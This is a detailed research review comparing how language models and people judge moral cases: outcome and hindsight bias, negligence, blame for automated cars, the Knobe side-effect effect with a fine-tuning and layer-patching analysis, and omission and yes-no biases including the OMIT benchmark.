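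When the better tool had failed through bad luck, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no comparable effect. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed the effect of failure clearly, while in the Claude and GPT models it was small at most. The effect was also much weaker when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that something had broken, so giving it some weight is not obviously a mistake. Hindsight in moral judgment is not obviously a mistake either, because a bad outcome is sometimes evidence of carelessness. Instructing the models to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%.

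### What the agent could have known

Negligence falls between an accident and an intended harm, since the agent is unaware of a danger but should have known about it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) varied what the agent knew or could have known. In their stories, two patients need the same kidney, and Patient B's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. Patient B either knew of the risk, did not know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of finding out. The researchers gave the stories to 12 models, seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 19 configurations, and compared the ratings with published human data.

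The models rated Patient B about equally responsible for knowing the risk and for failing to find out about it, and much less responsible when the information was unavailable. A legal standard of negligence would also treat avoidable ignorance roughly like knowledge. But human ratings hardly changed across the three conditions. Hosseini and colleagues cite Cushman for the view that people often rely on intuitive heuristics rather than on what the agent knew. That is an odd reading of Cushman, since belief had the largest effect on all four judgments in his first two experiments. The stories may explain why these human ratings differ from Cushman's results. Participants may have doubted that anyone could be unaware that heavy drinking is harmful, and the harm in these stories falls on the agent, while in Cushman's it falls on someone else.

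Another set of stories varied whether Patient B had stopped the harmful behavior after the diagnosis. Stopping made people assign Patient B less responsibility for the illness, and especially for missing out on the kidney, but had little effect on how responsible they held Patient B for the behavior itself. Models mostly showed the same pattern. Averaged over both conditions, their rating of responsibility for the behavior was 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people.

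Models differed from people on whether blame should affect who gets the kidney. Among human participants, 67.6% chose the patient without the harmful habit. Models with reasoning switched on chose that patient 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%, and most configurations nearly always preferred to decide at random. Models also rated deciding by past behavior as more unfair than people did (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9). Models therefore separate responsibility from its consequences more sharply than people do. But being denied a kidney is not a punishment, and someone can consistently blame a patient and still think that hospitals should ignore blame. The result therefore provides little evidence about how harshly the same models would punish a drunk driver.

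### Blaming a machine for the same crash

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) holds the conduct and the harm fixed and changes who was driving. It repeats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an earlier experiment in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash of a partly automated car, caused either by the human driver or by the automated driving system. On a ten-point scale of blame, people gave the machine 7.92 and the human driver 7.42. GPT-4 gave 9.01 and 8.30, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. GPT-4's bias is only somewhat larger than people's in points (0.71 compared with 0.50), but its Cohen's d is more than three times as large (0.99 compared with 0.27) because its ratings varied much less.

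Some of the extra blame may be meant for the manufacturer, since the question about the machine covered both the driving system and its manufacturer. In a second study, the crashes were bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of the car, but GPT-4 still rated the machine's action as more harmful and more wrong than the same action by a person. Both models and a new group of participants also blamed machines more than people in a newly written crash story that was unlikely to be in the training data, which makes it less likely that the models' bias comes from repeating published studies.

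The bias may have a different cause in models than in people, as Chu and colleagues suggest. The original human study attributes it partly to the stronger negative feelings that machine-caused crashes provoke. GPT-4 also rated its feelings as more negative after those crashes, but a model can produce that rating without feeling anything. In some sessions, the models answered that they had no emotions to report.

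### Whether models separate wrongness from punishment

These experiments do not test Cushman's main result directly. Almeida and colleagues asked about blame and punishment but not about wrongness. Chu and colleagues asked about wrongness but kept the harm the same. Nie and colleagues coded their stories for five factors, which did not include the agent's belief or the outcome. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models rated blame and punishment separately for stories about negligence, but the experiment varied induced anger rather than the outcome. With reasoning enabled, anger tended to raise both ratings, as it does in people.

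The closest thing to evidence is that GPT-4, given paired cases with different outcomes, rated the lucky and unlucky agents about equally negligent but blamed the unlucky one more. This resembles the split that Cushman found, because negligence, like wrongness, is a judgment about conduct. But negligence is a narrower question than wrongness, and the evidence comes from one model and one set of materials.

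A researcher could test this directly by using Cushman's design with eight new stories, writing each in eight versions and asking each of the four questions in a separate conversation. Collecting 20 answers for each of the 256 combinations of story, version and question would give 5,120 answers per model. The sample size would still be eight stories, because Cushman also treated each story as a single case. If a model separates the judgments as people do, the outcome should explain about 3% of the variation in wrongness and permissibility and about 20% in blame and punishment. A model that gave higher ratings to more unpleasant stories would show similar percentages for all four judgments.

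A shortcut would be less likely to reproduce people's judgments of the version with the second piece of hot metal. That version adds an injury, yet people blame Jenny less and judge her action about as wrong as before. A model that raised its blame rating whenever a story mentioned an injury would rate her as more blameworthy.

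## Calling harmful side effects intentional

In experiments on accidents and failed attempts, the story specifies what the agent wanted, and participants decide how much to blame her. But how bad an outcome is can also affect whether people say the agent caused it intentionally. The main evidence concerns side effects, which are outcomes an agent foresees but isn't aiming at.

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story replaces "harm" with "help". The chairman is equally indifferent to the environment in both stories,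 yet 82% of people said he harmed it intentionally and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends his squad up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out, 70% said he didn't do so intentionally. Psychologists call this difference between harmful and helpful side effects the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

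Larger studies have mostly replicated the asymmetry. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, measured a Cohen's d of 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder gave the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% called the harm intentional while 92.5% said the help was not intentional. However, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a Persian-language study of 416 Iranian students, did not find the asymmetry in any of its scenarios, though only 26 people read each one.

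### Why people might judge this way

Knobe also asked people to rate how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, the average rating was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional (r = 0.53). Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise may explain why people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones. That explanation leaves open whether people are making a mistake.

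One view is that people are right to call the harm intentional, because moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non Autistic* supports this view by pointing out that the asymmetry between harmful and helpful side effects persists when the question uses verbs such as "decide" or "oppose". The rival view is that people have a morally neutral concept but misapply it. The harm upsets them and they want to blame the chairman, so they overstate how intentional his action was.

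A third explanation is based on norms. People expect one another to prevent harm and welcome benefits, so someone who doesn't care about causing a harm shows an unusually tolerant attitude to it, while indifference to a benefit doesn't show a wish for it. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes two findings that fit this account. When researchers made the harming chairman more reluctant and the helping chairman more welcoming, people judged the two actions equally intentional. And when people could answer that the chairman brought about the outcome "knowingly", they chose that for both stories and rarely chose "intentionally". These findings are a serious problem for the claim that moral valence changes the concept of intentional action itself, because the stories still differ in valence.

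Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, argue that no single mechanism explains both why people call harmful side effects intentional and why they deny that helpful ones are. They added a neutral story in which the chairman's plan turns a product yellow. People had almost no emotional reaction to it but still called the color change more intentional than helping the environment, so a lack of emotion can't explain why people deny that the help was intentional. In another experiment, people who felt stronger negative emotion rated harms as more intentional, but not benefits. People rated benefits as less intentional when they thought few others would act that way.

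Other evidence on emotion is mixed. Zucchelli (2019) found a smaller effect in people high in alexithymia (difficulty recognising one's own emotions), but *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not mediate the influence of moral considerations on these judgments. Ngo and colleagues also mention that patients with blunted emotions after damage to the front of the brain still showed the effect.

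### Models given the chairman story

Almeida and colleagues also gave the chairman story to their four models. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional in every valid answer and the help intentional in none. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference, with a Cramér's V of 0.39 compared with 1.00 for the other three, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value for Knobe's participants is √(27.2 / 78), or about 0.59, so three of the models showed a larger effect than people did and Llama 2 showed a smaller one.

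Claude 2.1's ratings of blame and praise differed much less than those of the other models or of people. In the help story it gave a praise rating of 3 every time. If the gap between blame and praise produced the asymmetry in intentionality, Claude 2.1 should have shown a smaller asymmetry too, but it did not. However, yes-or-no answers at 100% and 0% can hide differences in how strongly a model favors one answer.

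Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) had earlier found the same lack of variation. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, they collected about 1,000 answers from GPT-3.5, which varied so little that they could not carry out their planned analysis. Models may have learned the expected answers, since this is one of the best-known stories in the field. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) includes a set of rules distilled from many example questions. One rule names the Knobe effect and gives "yes" as the answer for the harm and "no" for the help.

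For newer models, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, included both of Knobe's experiments among 12 studies that they ran on 10 models. One of their scores measures whether people and models agree that an effect exists:

agreement = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

Here π_h is the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the model's data. Knobe's results put π_h close to 1, so the score is almost equal to π_a. A model that always called the harm intentional and the help unintentional would score nearly 1 despite exaggerating the effect, so Liu and colleagues also compare effect sizes. Across the 12 studies, they found limited and inconsistent agreement with people, and larger models did not reliably do better. This overall result combines very different tasks, from framing to strategic games, so it is weak evidence about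 side effects in particular.

### Before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked where in a model's training the effect comes from. They took 80 short vignettes from Ngo and colleagues, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. They asked models to rate whether he intentionally caused the deaths, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional).

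The main comparison used the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues sampled 283 answers per vignette from each version, drawing the temperature at random between 0.85 and 1.15. They subtracted the average rating for helpful side effects from the average for harmful ones. They later repeated this procedure with two smaller models and one larger one. In the table, the ratings for harm and help come from the fine-tuned versions or from people.

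| | Gap in base version | Harm | Help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The gap grew in all six models. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is the main source of the effect, and that models often amplify human biases.

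The second conclusion depends heavily on the human figure of 3.15, which comes from 22 people in Zucchelli's alexithymia study who rated 20 of the 80 vignettes. Even by that standard, only the two larger Gemma models exaggerate the effect, while the Llama and Mistral models show about half of it. Ngo and colleagues had 283 people rate 30 longer versions of these vignettes and estimated the effect at 1.41 points on a scale from 1 to 8. That is equivalent to about 2.0 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which would put the Llama and Mistral models fairly close to people. Only 20 people rated all 80 vignettes. They did so in a brain scanner, and they showed a weaker asymmetry than the participants in Ngo and colleagues' other two experiments.

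The gap between the harm and help ratings doesn't show another difference from people, who mostly deny that the helpful side effect was intentional. Five of the six fine-tuned models rated it as more intentional than their base versions did, and four rated it above the middle of the scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fine-tuning raised the rating for harm by 2.56 points and the rating for help by 1.20. Much of the change was therefore a general rise in ratings of intentionality. Gemma-2-27B was the only model in which the rating for harm rose and the rating for help fell.

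### Whether fine-tuning creates the effect

A gap near zero in a base model can mean that it treats harmful and helpful side effects alike, or that it can't use the scale. Nothing has trained base models to express a judgment as a number from 0 to 10. Suppose that a share q of a model's answers depends on the story, with a gap of g points between harm and help, while the rest are numbers picked regardless of the story. Then

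observed gap = q × g

Raimondi and colleagues measured a gap of 0.24 in base Llama-3.1-8B and 1.60 in its fine-tuned version. The base model would show exactly this smaller gap if it had the same underlying gap as the fine-tuned version but only 15% of its answers depended on the story. The effect could therefore have been present before fine-tuning, though the data don't prove that it was. Fine-tuning might have taught the model to answer the question rather than to judge side effects differently.

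To help separate these possibilities, researchers could have the base model rate control stories in which Bill wants to kill the babies and others in which he doesn't know the gadget is dangerous. If it gave both about the same rating, its answers about side effects would be uninformative. If its ratings clearly differed and it still showed no side-effect effect, the case that fine-tuning produces the effect would be much stronger. Researchers could also avoid the number scale by comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

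Raimondi and colleagues used a single prompt format throughout because small changes in wording can alter moral judgments. This makes the two versions of each model easier to compare, but it leaves open whether the base versions would have shown the effect with another format. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

The paper claims in some places that fine-tuning introduces the bias, and in others that it amplifies an asymmetry already latent in the base model. The second claim is more cautious and fits the data at least as well, since three of the four larger base models already leaned slightly in the human direction. Neither claim identifies which part of fine-tuning is responsible, the training on example answers that teaches a model to follow instructions or the later training on human preferences. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of base and fine-tuned models, which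 concerns inaction, has a similar measurement problem.

### Layer patching

To look for the effect inside the models, Raimondi and colleagues used a method called layer patching. A language model of this kind passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token. Because a base model and its fine-tuned version have the same structure, a researcher can move these numbers from one to the other:

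1. Run the base model on a vignette and record the residual stream after a chosen layer, say layer 11.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same vignette, and after layer 11 replace its residual stream with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model finish the computation and give a rating.
4. Do this for all 80 vignettes, calculate the gap between harm and help, and then repeat everything for each of the other layers.

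Patching at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. The team had earlier compared the average residual streams for harmful and helpful vignettes. These averages differed little in the base models but clearly in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned ones. The team concludes that fine-tuning puts the bias in a specific set of layers, where patching can remove it.

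The patching result supports a weaker claim than that. The residual stream after layer 11 includes the output of every layer up to that point, so replacing it discards everything the first 11 fine-tuned layers did. The patched model combines the base model's lower layers with the fine-tuned model's upper ones. Patching at a later layer leaves fewer fine-tuned layers in use, so the gap should approach the base model's small gap no matter which layers produce the effect. A sudden drop in the gap between two neighboring layers would help locate the effect, but the lowest gap across all layers does not.

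The choice of layer 11 for Llama, which has 32 layers, is also hard to reconcile with a bias in the middle and later layers. The hybrid keeps the fine-tuned versions of layers 12 to 32, yet its gap is low. Either those layers depend on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers, or they can't properly use the base model's output. The published results can't rule out the second possibility, because they give the gap after patching but not the two averages used to calculate it. A model that answered 5 to every vignette would have a gap of zero. In Llama and Gemma, the patched gap is even smaller than the base model's, so patching did not restore the base model's ratings.

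Raimondi and colleagues checked whether patching leaves general abilities intact. On four standard benchmarks, the patched models scored on average between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points below the fine-tuned ones, and the paper compares the intervention to surgery. Some individual scores changed much more. Patched Mistral gained 5.9 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and lost 9.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On MMLU, all three patched models scored closer to the base version than to the fine-tuned one. Patching therefore seems to undo a good deal of fine-tuning, and the side-effect effect may have disappeared as part of that broader change.

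The reverse experiment, moving the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the base model, would be more informative. If the effect appeared while ratings of plainly intended and plainly accidental harms stayed the same, the transferred activations would have to contain something specific to side effects. A narrower patch that changed only the direction in which harmful and helpful vignettes differ would test the same idea while altering less of the residual stream.

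### Which explanations a model could test

Model results can't show whether calling the harm intentional is a mistake. A model trained on human writing and preferences would pick up the asymmetry whether it is part of the concept of intentional action or the result of a bias. The results are also weak evidence about emotion's role in the effect. A model can reproduce the effect without being upset about the environment, but the people whose answers it learned from may well have been upset.

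Models are more useful for testing the claim that the asymmetry is part of what "intentionally" ordinarily means. If that claim is true, the asymmetry should appear in how people use the word in writing, and a base model trained on a vast amount of text should have learned it. If a base model passed the control with Bill's gadget but still treated harmful and helpful side effects alike, that would count against the claim. It would not be decisive, because people may seldom write about side effects that nobody cared about.

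The explanation based on norms predicts that the gap will disappear when the harming agent is reluctant and the helping agent is pleased, and also when "knowingly" is one of the possible answers. Researchers could test both predictions on a model with new stories. A model that had only learned to answer "yes" for harm and "no" for help would still show the gap in the first case. Researchers could also test the model on the yellow product, which that rule doesn't cover and which people rate between the harm and help cases.

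## Preferring inaction to action

Knobe's chairman doesn't aim to harm the environment, but he does so through an action. People often judge an equal harm more leniently when it results from inaction. This tendency is called omission bias, a term that also covers preferring inaction when acting would lead to a better outcome. Much of the case that language models exaggerate human moral biases depends on findings about omission bias.

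### How people judge doing nothing

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) compared people's judgments of harmful acts and harmful omissions. In one story, John, a tennis player, has dinner with a stronger opponent the night before their match. John knows that cayenne pepper makes his opponent ill and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, he recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. John wants his opponent to fall ill in both endings, yet participants often rated the recommendation as more immoral than the silence. Those who did so tended to think that John's silence did not cause the illness.

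In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked participants to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 makes the child safer, but many participants would accept only a much lower one. Refusing a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000, for example, leaves the child twice as likely to die. Participants were even more reluctant when told that only some children were at risk from the vaccine and that no test could identify them, although the overall death rate was the same.

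### Whether the preference is a mistake

Calling this preference a bias assumes that acting and not acting are morally equivalent when motives and outcomes are the same. James Rachels defended this assumption in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, two men will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other goes in to do the same, finds his cousin has slipped and is already drowning, and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first.

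Other philosophers hold that the distinction matters. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot describes a driver hurrying to rescue five people. The driver may leave a sixth person to die elsewhere, but may not run over someone trapped on the road, though one person dies and five live either way. Warren Quinn (1989) explained this in terms of rights, arguing that if others could kill you whenever that prevented more deaths, your body would not really be yours to control. Someone who accepts this can consistently refuse both to cause a harm and to act to prevent an equal one. Rachels' example may also hide the difference, because both men are so malicious that little else affects our judgment of them.

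Refusing the vaccine is harder to defend in this way, because the same child faces both risks and vaccinating does not sacrifice one person for others. Whether a preference for inaction is an error therefore depends on the dilemma. But neither side of this debate would defend changing a decision because someone has reworded the question.

### One dilemma in four versions

When the question is whether to do something, "no" is also the answer that favors inaction. A model that often says "no" may prefer inaction, or it may just be biased toward answering "no". To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary both what inaction leads to and whether "yes" means acting or not acting.

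404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example about a roommate that can be extended to do this. In the first situation, you are on an important call when your roommate needs help. In the second, you are already helping your roommate when the call is about to start. The last three columns show how three simple respondents would answer.

| Situation | Question | Always helps | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
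|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | yes | no | no |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | no | yes | no |
| With your roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | no | no | no |
| With your roommate | Do you stay with your roommate? | yes | yes | no |

Any single row fits at least two of these respondents, but the whole pattern of answers identifies each one. Real respondents are usually a mixture. If p₁ to p₄ are the proportions of "yes" answers in the four rows, the three tendencies are:

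preference for helping = (p₁ − p₂ − p₃ + p₄) / 2

preference for inaction = (p₂ + p₄ − p₁ − p₃) / 2

bias toward "no" = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 2

Each of the three measures runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a model says "yes" to the four questions 40%, 30%, 10% and 60% of the time. Its preference for helping is then 0.3, its preference for inaction 0.2 and its bias toward "no" 0.3. If the researcher had asked only the two questions about leaving, the model would have said "no" 75% of the time, and the researcher could not have told how much of that was due to the preference for inaction and how much to the bias toward "no".

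### Cheung and colleagues' four studies

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a research participant would.

In the first study, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, the models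 chose inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Rule-following alone would not explain this pattern, because it would favor inaction only when acting broke a rule.

The preregistered second study used reworded questions to separate the preference for inaction from the yes–no bias. The models showed both, while the answers of 474 new participants stayed fairly stable across wordings. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports GPT-4o as an exception to the bias toward "no".

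For the third study, also preregistered, the researchers adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They compared questions about doing something with questions about not doing it. According to 404 Media, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points among the 491 participants and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. The models also preferred inaction in these dilemmas, but Dolan reports that people did not, so the models were not enlarging a human bias here.

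404 Media also gives figures for questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it did not. A preference for inaction alone would have made the models less altruistic than people when helping required action, but the two groups were about equal. The simplest explanation is that the models were also more altruistic overall, at about 75% compared with 50%, and that a preference for inaction lowered their rate by about 25 points when helping required action and raised it by about 25 points when it did not.

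### Models with and without chat training

The fourth study compared three models with the same pretraining: base Llama 3.1, its chat version, and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on people's choices in experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. Maier told Dolan that developers' and users' ideas of good chatbot behavior had produced the biases, and that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect them.

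Including Centaur makes this comparison more informative than comparing only a base model with its chat version. Centaur has also had further training but lacks the biases, so further training does not always produce them. Because Centaur was trained to answer questions from experiments, noisy answers are a less likely explanation for its lack of bias than for a base model's.

However, Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, and people showed little or no bias toward "no", so the training could have removed a bias already present in Llama. As with the side-effect effect, control questions would help show whether the base model lacks the biases. The study also covers only one family of models.

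### What lies behind a "no"

A model may answer "no" because of what the answer means, but also because it favors the word itself, favors the option printed last, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, shows that these causes are easy to confuse. People have a slight tendency to agree with statements in surveys. Braun tested five models on nine tasks involving legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid, and concluded that in English the models instead favor the word "no", whether it means agreeing or disagreeing.

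Braun's own counts fit a tendency to reject the proposed statement better than a preference for the word "no". When Llama-3.1-8B chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the second for 479 of 3,394 English questions. Asked whether it agreed with the first option, it said "no" 1,115 times. Asked whether it disagreed, it said "yes" 2,004 times. It therefore rejected the first option more often under both questions, even when doing so meant saying "yes". Over the two questions together, four of the five models said "yes" more than half the time, and GPT-4o said it 49% of the time. Braun missed this by comparing the "no" answers to the question about disagreeing with the earlier choices of the second option, although "no" there meant the first.

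*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these causes in ten models, using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. Some prompts listed "yes" first and others "no", to show how much of the bias depends on position. In another set of prompts, letters replaced the words, with "A" meaning yes in some and no in others. Any remaining bias is toward approving or rejecting, regardless of the answer's position or label.

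Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had the largest bias. Without reasoning, it scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means the model always chooses "no" and 1 means it always chooses "yes". The word accounted for −0.70 of this, the position for −0.21, and the verdict for almost nothing. The exact size is uncertain because many of the model's responses contained no readable answer. With reasoning enabled, the bias shrank by 0.70.

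Models from 2026 generally have a much weaker tendency toward "no". Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes" (0.07 and 0.12 in two settings), and GPT-5.6 Luna scored about −0.08. Claude Opus 5 still leaned toward "no" without reasoning, but this tendency almost disappeared at its maximum reasoning setting.

Despite its small score, Luna had a different bias, leaning toward approving by 0.42 when letters replaced the words. This lean seems to come largely from the contrast between "approve" and "oppose". When Huang asked two full questions about opposite courses of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

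Researchers can also avoid the problem by having models state their decisions in their own words. In Huang's tests, a second model classified each answer by the course of action it described as the decision. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions correlated strongly with the models' ratings of the two courses (median correlation 0.87).

### OMIT

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger set of dilemmas for measuring omission bias. Each dilemma comes in two versions, called frames, in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying badly injured in the road. In the first frame, a friend who knows how to put it down humanely is waiting for your decision, and you are asked, "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is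 about to do it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who wants it left alone should answer the reverse. The paper counts "no" to both questions as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias.

The researchers started from 680 morally ambiguous scenarios in an existing collection and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs, which produced 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair five times, reasoning as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the 218 pairs in which at least two of these simulated philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes. They expected hard choices to encourage inaction, partly because Ritov and Baron had found that uncertainty about a vaccine's risk made people more reluctant to use it.

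The eight models in the main test answered without these philosophical instructions:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.151 |
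| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.427 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | −0.164 |

In each of the three families, the larger model said "no" to both questions less often. The models in a family may also differ in their training, so Lee and colleagues don't claim that this pattern holds in general. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of saying "no" to both questions, but it said "yes" to both more often than any other model, so it was not especially consistent. Five other models said "no" to both at rates between 0.060 (GPT-4o) and 0.252 (GLM-4.6).

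These rates are higher than they would be for an ordinary set of dilemmas. The eight models averaged 0.30 on the selected pairs but only about 0.17 on random samples from all 657. OMIT also has no human data, so it cannot show whether models prefer inaction more than people do.

### Whether OMIT measures omission bias

Both questions in a pair ask about acting, so "no" always means inaction. They correspond to the first and third rows of the roommate table. With p₁ and p₃ as the proportions of "yes" answers to the two questions, the formulas given there imply:

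("no" to both) − ("yes" to both) = 1 − p₁ − p₃ = preference for inaction + bias toward "no"

The last column of the OMIT results is therefore the sum of the two biases, which OMIT cannot separate. Gemma-3-12B's 0.541 could come entirely from a preference for inaction, entirely from a tendency to say "no", or from both. Larger models score lower, which could likewise mean that either bias weakens with size.

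Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias is more than an artifact of wording, and they found that models answered "no" to both questions more often when the simulated philosophers disagreed more. This pattern doesn't rule out a bias toward one word, though. Huang found that such a bias also has its largest effect when a model is close to undecided, so it too would appear mostly in contested dilemmas. Adding two questions to each pair, in which "yes" means inaction, would separate the biases. For the deer dilemma, these could be "Will you leave your friend waiting?" in the first frame and "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the second.

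In some pairs, doing nothing also means something different in each frame. In one pair, you owe a relative money. The first frame asks whether you will start repaying it, and the second asks whether you will cancel a transfer you have already scheduled. Letting the transfer go through counts as inaction, but it also carries out your earlier decision, which a model may be respecting when it leaves the transfer alone. In the deer story, stopping the friend also interferes with someone else's action. The researchers did remove one problem of this kind by never making the other person a superior, since a model might say "no" out of obedience to one.

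### Four prompts for reducing the bias

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models to think before answering. The first told them to reason step by step. The second had them give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite and then answer again. The third had them give a tentative answer, imagine the situation with the default reversed and then answer the original question. The fourth had them state a general moral principle, without using the words "yes" or "no", and then apply it to the question. The table gives averages over the eight models.

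| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Argue for the opposite | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagine the reversed default | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |
| State a principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |

Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the average lean toward "no" or inaction, since "no" to both and "yes" to both became equally common. It made the models only moderately more consistent, because some double "no" answers became double "yes" answers. Results also varied widely between models. Stating a principle first reduced the rate of double "no" answers from 0.298 to 0.055 in Gemma-3-27B but raised it from 0.491 to 0.896 in Llama-3.1-8B.

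The two prompts that made things worse both ask for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that models then justify an early preference for inaction, while reasoning about principles first helps them reach a stable view of the outcome. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to report a colleague who illegally gives medicine to poor patients. Llama-3.1-70B originally answered "no" both to filing a report and to withdrawing one already submitted. With step-by-step reasoning, it gave weight to the patients' needs in both versions of the question and consistently favored letting the colleague continue.

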